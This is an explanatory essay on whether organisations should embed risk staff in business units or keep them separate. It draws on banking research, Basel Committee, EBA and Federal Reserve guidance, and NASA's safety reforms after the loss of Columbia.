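# Embedding risk staff in business units or keeping them separate

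## What risk staff do and where they can be placed

Banks, insurers, energy companies and many other organisations take risks to earn money. They employ risk staff, together called the risk function, to identify, measure and limit the risks that other parts of the organisation take. The parts that earn revenue or build products, such as a trading desk or a product team, are called business units. An organisation with a risk function has to decide how closely its risk staff should work with the business units they check. Regulators and management researchers have considered this question most in banking, especially since the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Companies that develop AI models now face the same question about the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

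### A trader asks for a larger position

Suppose a bank's trader holds $200 million of one type of bond and wants to hold $500 million. If the price rises, the bank earns more and the trader can expect a larger bonus. If it falls, the bank bears the loss. Before the purchase goes ahead, a risk manager has to understand the position, measure it and be able to refuse the purchase.

Understanding means knowing what could make the bonds lose value, who would buy them if the bank had to sell quickly, and which of the bank's other holdings would fall on the same day. Banks have failed at this in basic ways. In an unsigned 2008 essay for *The Economist*, reprinted by CFO magazine, a bank risk manager recalled how the bank had built up large holdings of collateralised debt obligations, which are packages of debt that banks divide into slices, with the lower slices absorbing losses first. The staff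 who watched market prices thought the slices were a credit matter, meaning that the danger was borrowers failing to repay. The credit staff thought they were a matter of market prices because the bank held them among its trading assets, so neither department took charge of them.

To measure risk, banks commonly use value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. According to its annual filing for 2025, JPMorganChase applies each day's market price changes from the previous 12 months to its current holdings, which gives a year of hypothetical daily gains and losses. From the worst of these, it derives an amount that actual losses should exceed on about five trading days in every hundred. In 2025, losses exceeded that amount on 12 of 259 days, close to the expected 13.

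The calculation has to cover whole portfolios, because losses do not simply add up. In 2025 the average figures for the investment bank's four types of trading risk (bonds and interest rates, currencies, shares, and commodities) added up to $85 million, but the combined figure was only $34 million because the four seldom produce large losses on the same day. A risk manager with figures for the whole bank can see these offsets, which a trader who knows the bonds on one desk cannot. One position can still raise a figure sharply. The figure for shares averaged $17 million over the year but peaked at $138 million, which the bank attributed to a single position that arose from a client's business.

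Value-at-risk assumes that the near future will resemble the past year. Risk managers therefore also run stress tests, which calculate the loss under an imagined shock, and compare the result with a limit. Someone still has to choose the shock. The essayist and colleagues did not believe that the top-rated slices could fall by more than about 1%, but they then fell by 20%. On a $500 million position, a 1% fall loses $5 million and a 20% fall loses $100 million.

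Risk staff rule out many trades in advance by setting limits on what each desk may hold. At the essayist's bank, they also had to approve individual transactions. When they refused one, senior traders telephoned to complain, and the business usually would not accept the decision, especially when the profits looked large. Sometimes risk staff help redesign a trade instead. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, report that portfolio managers would bring three trades to Gregoriy Zhikarev, a risk manager at JP Morgan, whose model might show that all three added to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten the manager had not wanted that, and the two of them redesigned the trades together.

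This work is called challenge, which means questioning a business decision with enough knowledge and standing to change it. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision, and its *Corporate governance* (2026) guidance calls for risk staff to be "able and willing" to challenge the business on every risk-related matter. Staff can be able without being willing, or willing without being able, because ability depends largely on what they know about the trade and willingness on what they stand to lose by objecting to it.

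### Three lines, and what they leave open

Banks usually describe the division of labour as three lines. On the trading desk, the first line is the trader and the desk's managers, who take the risk and are responsible for it day to day. The risk manager belongs to the second line, which oversees the risks that the first line takes. The second line also includes compliance staff, who check that the bank obeys laws and rules. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors.

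This scheme only partly settles where the risk manager belongs. The Basel Committee expects a bank's second line to be independent of the first, yet accepts that risk managers commonly work closely with particular business units. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), whose position paper defines the model, treats the lines as roles and lets each organisation decide how to arrange its departments. An organisation may blend first-line and second-line roles or separate them, and one person may hold both. The IIA adds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge are part of management's own decisions. Independence from management is a defining feature only of internal audit.

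### Five decisions inside one word

Embedding means placing risk staff inside the team they check, so that they share its meetings, tools and often its managers. Separation means keeping risk staff in their own unit with their own managers. Each term covers five decisions that an organisation can make independently: where risk staff sit, who manages and appraises them, what information they receive without having to ask, whether they advise or sign off, and how long they stay.

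Location is the easiest to see. A risk manager who sits among the traders hears their conversations and can ask questions without arranging a meeting. JP Morgan Private Bank moved to this model in 2007, and Kaplan and Mikes describe its risk managers routinely asking portfolio managers "what if" questions face to face and making them look at other scenarios.

The person who writes a risk manager's yearly appraisal may work in a different part of the firm. At the private bank, the risk managers reported both to business executives and to a central, independent risk function. Tanya Azarchs and Prodyot Samanta interviewed risk managers at investment banks for a 2005 article, summarised in the NC State ERM Initiative's *Best Practices for Structuring ERM Within the Organization* (ERM stands for enterprise risk management). The interviewees agreed on little about how to establish independence.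 In some firms the risk function reported to the chief financial officer, and in others directly to the chief executive. Pay matters as much to independence as the reporting line does. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), banks should set internal auditors' pay independently of the businesses and second-line functions they audit.

Getting information to risk staff is harder than setting up a reporting line. Under the same guidance, internal auditors have full and unconditional access to a bank's records, files and data, but a right of access mainly helps people who already know what to look for. The information a risk manager receives without asking depends on smaller things, such as whether he or she attends the morning meeting where a trader first suggests an idea. The essayist's department had its own reporting line to the board, but its members could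 receive a proposal only an hour before meeting the team that had worked on it for weeks.

Risk staff also differ in how much power they have over decisions. Some only give advice, which the business can ignore. Others can veto a decision, or must approve it, which makes them partly responsible for the result. The Basel Committee points out that a chief risk officer who sits on the committee that approves loans learns about them early, but may later have to criticise a loan that he or she helped to approve. Some banks therefore prefer to grant only a veto. Kaplan and Mikes describe another kind of power at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre that builds planetary spacecraft, where a board of independent technical experts sets the financial reserve for each part of a project. The board might require 10% to 20% for a simple extension of an earlier mission, and 50% to 75% for a component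 that has yet to work on Earth. The laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not fund the reserve.

The remaining decision is how long a risk manager stays with one team. A secondment is a temporary posting to another team before returning to the home unit. Rotation moves a reviewer to a different team or site after a set time, and a tenure limit is the longest a reviewer may stay with one. The Basel Committee recommends that banks periodically rotate internal auditors because continuously repeating similar tasks may weaken their critical judgement. Researchers have tested this idea on auditors and inspectors. Some banks also move staff back and forth between business and risk jobs. The Committee sees benefits in this because risk managers come to understand the business better, but it says nobody should then oversee activities they used to be responsible for.

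### Four common arrangements

Four combinations of these decisions are common, here in their typical form.

| Arrangement | Where they sit | Who manages and appraises them | What reaches them unasked | Advice or sign-off | How long they stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully embedded | Inside the team | The team's own manager | Most of what the team itself knows | Mainly advice; the team's manager decides | Open-ended |
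| Risk group for one business, managed by the risk function | Beside the team or near it | A chief risk officer for that business | Daily figures and a good deal of informal talk | Sets limits and can refuse requests | Often years, with possible moves to other businesses |
| Central unit | In its own offices | The head of the risk function | Formal reports and finished proposals | Sets organisation-wide limits; approves or refuses large requests | Years in the unit, with no lasting tie to one team |
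| Outside reviewers | In another organisation | Their own employer | Little beyond what law or contract provides | A written opinion; sign-off where law or contract grants it | The length of the engagement, which the client may renew |

Actual organisations often fall between the rows. JP Morgan Private Bank, with its double reporting line, was somewhere between full embedding and a group that the risk function manages. JPMorganChase's filing describes a clearer example of such a group. The bank's treasury manages the risk that interest rate changes pose to its loans, deposits and investments. A dedicated risk group sets and monitors the limits and reports to a chief risk officer for the treasury and corporate area. A bank that fully embedded its whole second line would not meet the Basel Committee's demand for independence, but a company outside banking is free to choose that arrangement.

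Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, had a small central risk group when Kaplan and Mikes studied it. No single staff group could know every operation of such a company in detail, so the chief risk officer ran dozens of workshops a year. In these, employees from all levels voted anonymously, on a scale of 1 to 5, on the size and likelihood of each risk and the strength of existing controls. The workshops gave the central group some of the knowledge that an embedded risk manager picks up in daily work. Outside reviewers, whom the IIA calls external assurance providers, come in because a law or regulator expects it, or because managers or the board want an outside check. Like them, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's expert board works only periodically, needing to meet just once or twice a year, but it has control over project budgets that few outsiders have.

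### Why the choice is hard

Risk managers tend to know more and have more influence the closer they work to the business. One who works beside the traders hears of the larger bond position while it is still an idea, understands what drives the price, and knows the traders well enough that they will listen. In the essayist's account, the separate reporting line was meant to protect the risk department's objectivity, but it also hurt relations with the traders, who came to see the department as an obstacle to their bonuses. Risk managers often had a negative gut reaction to a transaction but struggled to find firm arguments against people who knew it far better, and they reluctantly agreed to marginal deals. This is one insider's recollection, written after heavy losses, though it is unusually specific about how the pressure worked.

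Risk staff may, however, become less willing to object as they get closer to the business. Practitioners say that risk staff "go native" when they come to share the aims and assumptions of the team they are meant to check and stop questioning it. Kaplan and Mikes favour embedded risk managers for financial firms, but they say the chief danger is that these managers become "deal makers rather than deal questioners". Interviews by Azarchs and Samanta suggest that a risk team with too little influence only calculates value-at-risk, writes reports and tells people afterwards what they did wrong, while a team with too much gets caught up in everyday transactions and begins to behave like the business managers.

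The two effects are tendencies, and their size is uncertain. For *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, Power, Ashby and Palermo spent 18 months studying how British banks and insurers were changing their handling of risk after the crisis. Some risk functions tried to gain influence by working with the business as trusted advisers, others by training business staff and raising awareness of risk, and many did both. Both approaches conflicted with the three-lines model, which emphasises the second line's independence. Power and colleagues treat the conflict between business partner and independent adviser as a trade-off that each firm has to manage, and they decline to call either role healthier.

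Opinions differ on where to place risk staff. Some writers, including Kaplan and Mikes, would put risk managers beside the people who take the risks wherever those risks change quickly, as they do on a trading desk. Bank supervisors put independence from the business first, but accept close working contact as long as it preserves that independence. Others would combine the two approaches, as did the company in the case study *Stepping into the unknown*, which used independent and embedded risk managers side by side. Still others think authority matters more than location, so a risk manager with top management's backing can do the job from almost anywhere. In *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, Mikes (2014) followed two chief risk officers, at a power utility and a toymaker, who had small staffs and little formal authority. She suggests that risk staff may succeed best when they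 resist pressure to be either close or independent and instead get business managers to discuss risk among themselves.

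## The case for placing risk staff with the business

People who want risk staff close to the business usually begin with the kind of risk involved. Kaplan and Mikes argue that rules work well for controlling how employees behave but badly for the risks in a company's own strategic choices, which call for discussion and debate. A company can use a rule to limit a trader's positions, but no rule can determine whether a borrower's industry will look the same in three years, and the people who know most about that are often the ones who want to make the loan. On this view, risk staff who hope to change a decision have to take part in the discussions that lead to it.

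Most of the field evidence comes from Anette Mikes, who also studied the power utility and the toymaker. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) compares two large banks under the invented names Fraser Bank and Goethebank. Between 2001 and 2005 she held 75 interviews there with senior staff in risk, lending, finance and strategy, and Goethebank gave her an office in its central risk department so that she could watch people at work. She held 53 more interviews at five other institutions, Banks A to E, between 2006 and 2010. Her *Risk Management at Crunch Time* draws on a survey of the chief risk officers of fifteen large international banks and more than fifty interviews, all conducted between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the credit crisis. One risk officer's remark about models appears almost word for word in both papers, so their samples overlap and they are not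 two independent tests.

### How closeness leads to influence

A risk manager who spends time with the business learns things that are not in reports. Goethebank's risk function sent the board figures on market, credit and operational risk (losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events). Its chief risk officer thought the big dangers came from decisions such as whether to expand retail banking at home or abroad, and he asked how anyone could fit those into a monthly risk report. Senior risk officers learned about such matters in regular face-to-face meetings with the business lines. In the group's insurance business, line managers also presented "special risk reviews" to risk committees, which set aside 15 to 30 minutes for the figures and 45 to 90 minutes for the reviews.

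Goethebank's operational risk director had spent much of a long career in operations and acted as an adviser to the risk managers in each business unit. This encouraged them to report losses as they happened, since few people report their mistakes to someone they expect to punish them. The director also wanted to hear about near misses, which cost nothing and so never appear in the accounts.

Closeness also affects when risk staff hear of a deal. At the essayist's bank, proposals could arrive an hour before the meeting. Bank E made loans of close to a billion dollars to fast-growing companies in emerging markets. One bad loan could destroy the bank, and the risk function had to approve each deal beforehand. The chief credit officer never held a short meeting with the bankers who brought in the loans, wanting to know them well enough to tell when they were likely to be untruthful, when "the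 fervour for a deal" would cloud their judgement, and how to approach them to slow them down. The officer also told senior bankers in advance which market changes would lead to tighter lending, so they watched for the same signs and a refusal did not surprise them.

Supporters of placing risk staff close to the business can cite Bank E in answer to the worry that those staff will go native. Someone who has dealt with a banker for years can compare a new proposal with the banker's earlier ones and notice what is missing, which an outsider who sees only the proposal cannot do. Bank E's officers thought risk staff elsewhere were too easy to mislead. "It is amazing how many risk people you can fool," the chief credit officer told Mikes, and blamed a shortage of people willing to ask naive questions. But these officers also had the power to refuse a loan, so closeness alone cannot explain their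 influence.

Risk staff also have to speak the language of the people they check, as a quarrel over economic capital at Fraser Bank showed. Economic capital is an estimate of the money a bank needs to survive a very bad year. Mikes (2005) explains in *Enterprise risk management in action* that a bank that wants an AA credit rating needs enough to stay solvent over a year with 99.97% confidence, because firms with that rating have historically defaulted about 0.03% of the time. Fraser divided this capital among its business units and deducted a charge for it when judging their profits, so a larger share made a unit look less profitable.

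In the mid-1990s Fraser's economic capital team came to believe that its method understated the risk some units were taking, and it proposed a new way of dividing up the capital. The fastest-growing unit, which also earned the largest profit, said its proposed share was unacceptably high. For two years the unit's experts argued that nobody else used the new method, and they accused the team's head of a personal vendetta. The head had presented the method at industry conferences as leading edge and could not believe that the bank's own managers rejected it. The whole team eventually left.

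A new group risk director then gave the job to a physicist who had worked in the very unit that had defeated the team. The two worked with a steering group that included the most powerful business units, and in November 2002 everyone approved a new method. Mikes counts it as a success because the risk function now helped design how the bank measured and rewarded its businesses. Someone who opposes placing risk staff close to the business could instead see the risk function giving way, since the method resembled the industry average, did not radically change any division's share, and may have assigned the fast-growing unit less capital than the risk staff would have liked.

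Managers begin to ask for the advice if it proves useful. The chief risk officer at one of the fifteen banks was pivotal in the decision to enter the Chinese market and then helped the bank buy a stake in a major Chinese bank. Regulators can require a bank to have a risk function, but several of the officers worried that their departments relied too heavily on that authority. Mikes argues that their influence on the business depended instead on the authority they gained from the quality of what they said in strategic discussions.

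### Risk officers who trust models and those who doubt them

Mikes found that chief risk officers disagreed about how far to trust their models, and that this shaped how they dealt with the business. She calls the two attitudes quantitative enthusiasm and quantitative scepticism. Enthusiasts believe that better data and models let them manage more and more risks by numbers, and that the numbers reflect reality closely enough to be used to steer people's behaviour. Sceptics also use models, but they treat the results as signs of a trend, and experienced staff then adjust or override them.

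She sorted the fifteen officers into eight enthusiasts and seven sceptics by their answers to eight questions, such as whether one has to quantify a risk to manage it. They mostly agreed about market risk and about consumer loans, where banks have long records of many similar borrowers. They split in half over whether models were useful for operational and strategic risks.

Four more questions measured how much each officer took part in strategy, for example by advising on new ventures or joining board-level decisions. Eight of the fifteen stood out for their involvement, four of them enthusiasts and four sceptics, so officers with either attitude could have influence.

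Mikes calls the four influential enthusiasts strategic controllers. They had come closest to completing a set of models that compared what each business earned with the risk it took, and they had persuaded top management to use the results in planning and in judging performance. The modellers build their judgements into the model, which settles most disagreements early and leaves managers less to dispute when a figure comes out. The four influential sceptics were strategic advisors. They had about three decades of business experience and a long memory of what could go wrong, and they collected information about risks that nobody could measure in what Mikes calls the "bowels of the organization". They challenged the assumptions behind business plans and kept their models simple so that the results would start a discussion.

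The strategic advisor needs to know the business from the inside. The strategic controller needs this knowledge much less, which counts against the claim that risk staff must be close to the business to have any influence. Besides good models, controllers needed political skill and support from the top to get managers to accept the numbers. One bank in the sample had completed the methodology for measuring performance against risk, yet its chief risk officer had comparatively little say in strategy.

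In the 2011 paper, influence through models looks narrower. The chief risk officers of Fraser Bank and Banks A and B, all enthusiasts, had little part in strategic decisions, while those of Goethebank and Banks D and E, all sceptics, had a large part. Bank C's officer was an enthusiast who sat on the group's executive board. Mikes explains the difference with the idea of boundary-work, which the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced to describe how scientists argue about what counts as science. Risk staff do something similar when they define which problems belong to them.

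Bank A's chief risk officer reported trends in measured losses to the board but left scenarios of major change to the chief executive and the board. After the crisis, Bank B's director of risk methodologies said it had not been "my job" even to suggest the decisions that led to its losses. Both banks lost heavily, and the line between measuring and deciding protected their risk staff from blame. The sceptics deliberately kept the boundary between themselves and the business blurred, and accepted responsibility for the decisions they influenced.

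Bank D shows how this worked and how fragile it was. Its chief risk officer sat in quarterly reviews with the chief executive and the heads of the main businesses, and asked country managers to explain fast growth that had once earned them praise, such as a jump in market share from 7% to 30%. Another senior risk officer there described "condition creep", in which lending terms that the bank would have refused two years earlier gradually become acceptable as competitors relax theirs. Even with the chief risk officer in the reviews, risk managers found it very hard to be the first to call for a retreat, because local chief executives' pay depended on the profits they sent to the centre.

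Mikes acknowledges that blurring the boundary between risk staff and the business has drawbacks. The enthusiasts were better at building a distinct, independent expert function, and the sceptics lacked the prestige that complicated models bring. In the fifteen-bank study, the strongest enthusiasts came from banks with large investment-banking operations, while sceptics tended to work in more traditional lending, where staff judge each large loan separately. Much of Mikes's best evidence for knowing the business personally comes from corporate lending, where there is time for a long meeting, so it gives weaker support for placing risk managers on fast-moving trading desks.

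### Making tools that managers use

One risk manager can get to know only a limited number of traders and lenders. For *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) spent five years studying how risk managers at two UK-based banks dealt with this limit. They distinguish building personal connections with decision makers from what they call toolmaking, which means adopting, using and reworking tools such as regular reports or sets of scenarios. In their account, experts inside a company compete for the attention of decision makers, who can also get information from other departments, and tools help to explain which experts succeed.

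Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) compare the risk groups of two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo, in *How experts gain influence*, an article for managers. The two groups had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while few people noticed Anglo's outside its own specialism. The researchers attribute the difference to four skills. Saxon's risk managers kept looking inside and outside the bank for important issues where a risk perspective could be applied. They developed tools such as quarterly risk reports, built business managers' insights into them, and made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's group was good at only some of these things.

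Saxon's risk managers took in what business managers told them but kept control of the tools' design and use. A risk manager could maintain this limited kind of closeness from another floor, as long as they talked to the business often, listened, and could still decide what the report measured.

An earlier paper by the team followed a risk manager at an unnamed British bank over about ten years. As CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* recounts, she began as a "box-ticker", the researchers' name for an expert who gathers knowledge and passes it on from person to person. She once sent 10,000 booklets on the bank's view of risk around the bank. The chief risk director later brought in scenario planning and an early warning system, which top managers used in quarterly reviews of division heads' performance. The researchers found that this was possible because the tools were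 part of something top managers already cared about, such as the quarterly review, and because the risk staff stayed in the room to interpret them. The risk manager had remained a box-ticker when she relied on conversation alone. Without their makers present, the tools might have become just another report.

At nine each morning during the credit crisis, Bank C's chief risk officer received a list of the nine positions that could each cost the bank half a billion in a quarter. He accepted that some figures might be wrong, because the bank's independent price checks could take months. He therefore had information that other departments could not yet supply, which won him a place in the board's discussions of the bank's largest risks.

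### Influence and losses

None of these studies measured whether banks with close or influential risk staff lost less money. Banks A and B lost heavily and had risk staff who kept away from strategy, which fits the case for closeness. But two banks prove little, and Mikes does not give comparable loss figures for the banks whose risk staff worked closely with the business. In the fifteen-bank study, Mikes declined to link the roles to performance because the crisis was still unfolding and any link would have been a matter of judgement.

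The studies also rely heavily on what risk managers said about themselves. The scores for strategic involvement came from the chief risk officers' own answers, although Mikes also considered the interviews. The interviews at Banks A to E were mainly with senior risk officers, so they leave out the views of the bankers whom Bank E's chief credit officer claimed to understand well. Mikes's work at Fraser and Goethebank is stronger on this point because she also interviewed people outside the risk function and observed some of the work herself.

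People remember the loan refusals that turned out well. Bank E's deputy chief risk officer told Mikes about refusing a loan to an American sugar company that had good financial figures but depended on government subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. Nobody counted the borrowers that Bank E refused and that later prospered. The officer also cited Eastman Kodak as a company that had gone bankrupt without warning in its accounts, although the interviews ended in June 2010 and Kodak did not file for bankruptcy until January 2012. The officer was right that digital photography threatened Kodak, but the story shows how easily people can exaggerate an example of foresight when they retell it.

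Mikes also had ties to the people she studied. She had spent eighteen months advising the risk function at Standard Chartered, a British bank, and Deutsche Bank helped pay for her early fieldwork. She disclosed both ties, and researchers rarely get access to banks without such connections. Still, these ties may have made her more sympathetic to risk officers who wanted a larger role.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody in these studies varied where risk staff sat or who managed them. Most of the evidence concerns senior officers with access to the board. Goethebank's chief risk officer had about 30 people, all at headquarters, and his closeness consisted of meetings and a say over the board's agenda. The findings support frequent contact with the business, early involvement and practical knowledge of it. They provide much less evidence about a junior risk manager who sits on a trading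 desk and gets a yearly appraisal from the head of that desk.

Influential risk staff can also help a bank take more risk. Kaplan and Mikes, in *Risk Management*, see this as a benefit, since a company that understands its risks well can take on riskier projects and strategies. But Dobbin (2016), in *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, describes a less welcome result. Around the turn of the century, regulators brought in policies to limit risk-taking by banks, and many banks appointed chief risk officers. These banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) then soared. Dobbin argues that the risk experts were trying to secure a role for themselves in managing for shareholder value, and that other powerful groups also played a part. Banks that planned to buy more derivatives may also have been more willing to hire a chief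 risk officer, so the appointments may not have caused the increase. Still, if managers consult a risk officer because the advice helps them make money, the officer has a reason to keep giving such advice.

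## The case for keeping risk staff separate

People who favour separation think that risk officers have reason to please the business mostly because of who writes their appraisals, sets their bonuses and can dismiss them. They argue that a bank should not rely on a check that works only when the checker acts against his or her own interests. This view does not assume that risk managers are weak or dishonest.

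### When the desk manages its own checker

Suppose a trading position earns $5 million in nineteen years out of twenty and loses $150 million in the other. Over twenty years the desk would lose a net $55 million, so a risk manager is right to refuse the position. In any ordinary year, however, the refusal seems to have cost the bank $5 million. If the head of the desk writes the risk manager's appraisal, that missing profit will count against the risk manager almost every year. With a 5% chance of the loss each year, a risk manager who leaves after four years has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of leaving before the loss would have occurred.

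Bank supervisors have written rules to remove this pressure. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, banks should set risk staff's pay independently of any business the staff oversee, and judge them mainly on their own objectives. The chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and be able to meet it without executives present. Only the board or that committee should approve the officer's dismissal, and the bank should disclose the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

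The European Banking Authority, which writes common guidelines for banks and their supervisors in the European Union, lists four conditions for independence in its *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025). Control staff should do no operational work in the activities they check and should be organisationally separate from those activities. The head of a control function should not be subordinate to anyone who manages the activities, and banks should not link control staff's pay to the activities' performance.

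Moving the risk manager out of the trading desk does not end the pressure, because the chief executive may want the desk's profits too. The draft therefore proposed that control functions also be independent of senior management, and that the directors who supervise the executives directly oversee the pay of the heads of those functions. Banks have not opposed the principle. GBIC (2025), which speaks for the German banking industry, called the independence of control functions "a fundamental principle of governance" and objected when the EBA's draft deleted the word "independent" from two passages.

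### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

The investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia reached a similar conclusion about dependence. The shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that August blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme's managers had to keep to a budget and a schedule, and the safety staff who checked their decisions relied on the same programme for money.

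According to the board, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but did not raise independent questions. They also had little capacity to do their own detailed analysis. They could either accept the programme's engineering or argue against people who had more information.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office, and NASA set one up at its headquarters. But the office had no direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's space centres, who still depended on the centres and programmes for funds. The board that investigated the later loss of the shuttle Columbia wanted headquarters to pay for and direct the shuttle's safety staff. It also called for a separate engineering authority that would own the technical requirements, rule on every request to depart from them, and have no responsibility for cost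 or schedule.

In 2003 NASA created an Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers run their own tests and analyses on other teams' projects. NASA later gave "technical authority" to engineers and safety officers whose funding and chain of command are outside the projects they check. A chief engineer with this authority may still work with a project team every day, and the project manager remains responsible for the project's success.

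The accident is weaker evidence for keeping the people themselves separate. Engineers working on the shuttle suspected damage and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Safety staff with their own budget would have been freer to press the request, but they would first have had to hear about it and understand why it mattered.

### Who owns a bad decision

Supporters of separation also want it to be clear who made a decision. In the Basel Committee's scheme, the business units take the risks and answer for them. That scheme is harder to apply when risk staff help to shape a trade, as Gregoriy Zhikarev did at JP Morgan. If the trade loses money, the portfolio manager can point out that the risk manager helped design it. The risk manager also has to judge a trade that is partly his or her own work. The EBA's ban on operational work is meant for such cases.

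Shared work may also make the business less careful. A trader who expects a colleague from the risk function to catch mistakes has less reason to look for them. The Basel Committee wants risk staff to encourage business managers to assess risks critically themselves rather than rely only on the risk function's surveillance.

In the EBA's text, risk staff take part in decisions, but the business and ultimately the bank's top management remain accountable for them. The head of the risk function should be able to challenge management's decisions, and the bank should formally record the reasons for any objection. If the head of risk opposes a decision, it should go through a stricter approval process. After a loss, the bank can then establish who warned against the decision and who went ahead anyway.

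At Mikes's Bank B, a clear boundary between risk staff and the business gave risk staff a reason to stay silent about the decisions that led to heavy losses. Supporters of separation can answer that a duty to object in writing removes that excuse, but this works only for decisions that risk staff hear about in time.

### Adding up risks across the bank

A risk manager inside one business unit can also miss risks that add up across the bank. Suppose a bank's lending unit has lent $300 million to a property company, its bond desk holds $200 million of the company's bonds, and its derivatives desk has a $100 million claim on the same company. Each unit is within its own limit of $300 million. If the company fails, the bank has $600 million at stake, but a risk manager inside any one unit sees at most half of it.

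Other risks need a calculation that no single desk can do. Suppose two desks could each lose $10 million on a bad day. Under the usual simplifying assumption that gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, their combined loss on an equally rare bad day is √(a² + b² + 2ρab), where a and b are the two desks' losses and ρ, the correlation, measures how closely their results move together. If the results are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the combined loss is about $14 million. If they always move together, ρ is 1 and the loss is $20 million. Neither desk can work out ρ from its own records, because it depends on both desks' results.

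Someone therefore has to collect the figures from every business and make sure they are comparable. The Basel Committee expects risk reports to combine exposures into a bank-wide picture. The EBA asks for consistent terminology and compatible methods across the bank, which would be hard to achieve if each business appointed its own risk staff and let them choose their own methods.

This argument shows that a bank needs a central unit, but not that all risk staff should work there. Risk managers placed with the businesses could send their figures to a small central team. A central department also does not guarantee that anyone will see the whole risk. The essayist's risk department was independent of the business, yet nobody in it took charge of the packaged debt.

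### How much closeness supervisors allow

In *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015, republished in January 2026 as part of its consolidated guidelines), the Basel Committee accepts that risk managers often "work closely" with particular businesses, but asks that the risk function be "sufficiently independent" of them and play no part in generating revenue. The Committee does not define "sufficiently", so banks and national supervisors have to judge each arrangement.

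Under the EBA's guidelines, which took effect at the end of 2021, the risk function should be independent of the businesses it controls "but should not be prevented from interacting with them". The draft revision of August 2025 left this passage unchanged. The guidelines also allow large banks to set up a dedicated risk function for each major business, provided that a central one still covers the whole bank.

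American supervisors have recently become less specific about structure, at least for the staff who check a bank's models. This work, known as validation, involves examining whether a model's design makes sense, comparing its estimates with what happened, and monitoring it once it is in use. Guidance from 2011 dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge a model's developers, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

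The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says reviewers need enough expertise to criticise a model, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and enough standing to bring about changes. It does not specify which unit should validate models, and says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A validator could therefore work closely with the developers, although the guidance cites misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest.

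The agencies attribute the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They do not cite a comparison of banks with separate and embedded validators, so the change is weak evidence that structure is unimportant. Orrick reports complaints that examiners and banks had applied the old guidance too rigidly, especially at small community banks. The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the earlier threshold was $1 billion. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. It leaves out generative and agentic AI, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announced that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use such systems. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

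The table compares what the three texts allow. The American column covers only people who review models, while the other two cover the whole risk function.

| Arrangement | Basel Committee | EBA | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk staff work beside the business team | Yes | Yes, if they belong to a separate unit | No rule on location |
| The team's own manager is their boss | Hard to reconcile with "sufficiently independent" | No | No explicit ban, but reviewers must be independent enough to stay objective |
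| The team's results affect their pay | No | No | No explicit rule |
| Each business has its own risk group | No specific rule, but the risk function must cover the whole bank | Yes, at large banks that also have a central function | No rule |
| Risk staff take part in decisions | Yes, by influencing and challenging them, and sometimes through a veto | Yes, including on new products, but the business stays accountable | Reviewers need the standing to bring about changes |

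The strictest of these rules concern pay and management. None of the texts requires general physical distance between risk staff and the business, although the EBA mentions physically separating certain departments as one way to create information barriers between conflicting activities. Under all three, a risk manager could sit on a trading desk while someone else in the bank manages and pays them. Full embedding would fail both the EBA's test and the Basel Committee's.

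### Going around a separate unit

A separate unit can satisfy all these rules and still hear of a decision too late to change it, as the essayist's department often did. Supervisors partly address this problem. The Basel Committee expects senior managers to consult risk staff about major plans, and it warns against units that work in isolation and share little information. It also says a bank should delay launching a new product if it cannot yet manage the risks. Under the EBA's text, risk staff should help to approve new products. They should also assess exceptional transactions and report to the bank's top management before top management decides on them, and they should be able to send a change to an existing product through the formal approval process.

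These provisions apply when somebody recognises that a decision needs approval. A desk that adds a little to the same position every week may not trigger them, because it launches no new product and each purchase may be within its limits. The bank defines "significant change" itself, and business managers have an interest in a narrow definition. Risk staff can insist on a formal review only if they know about the change. Supervisors give risk staff a right to information, but let each bank decide how those staff hear about an idea before it becomes a proposal.

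Supporters of separation can reply that a bank should spend more on the separate unit. The unit can get position data directly from the trading system, so it does not depend on a trader's goodwill for information, and it can employ analysts who can test the business's claims. The Columbia board similarly criticised safety staff's lack of analytical capacity. Data feeds would show a position once it exists, but not the conversation in which a trader first suggests it. Some researchers have measured some of what reviewers lose through distance, and others have found that structural reform can leave the balance of power unchanged.

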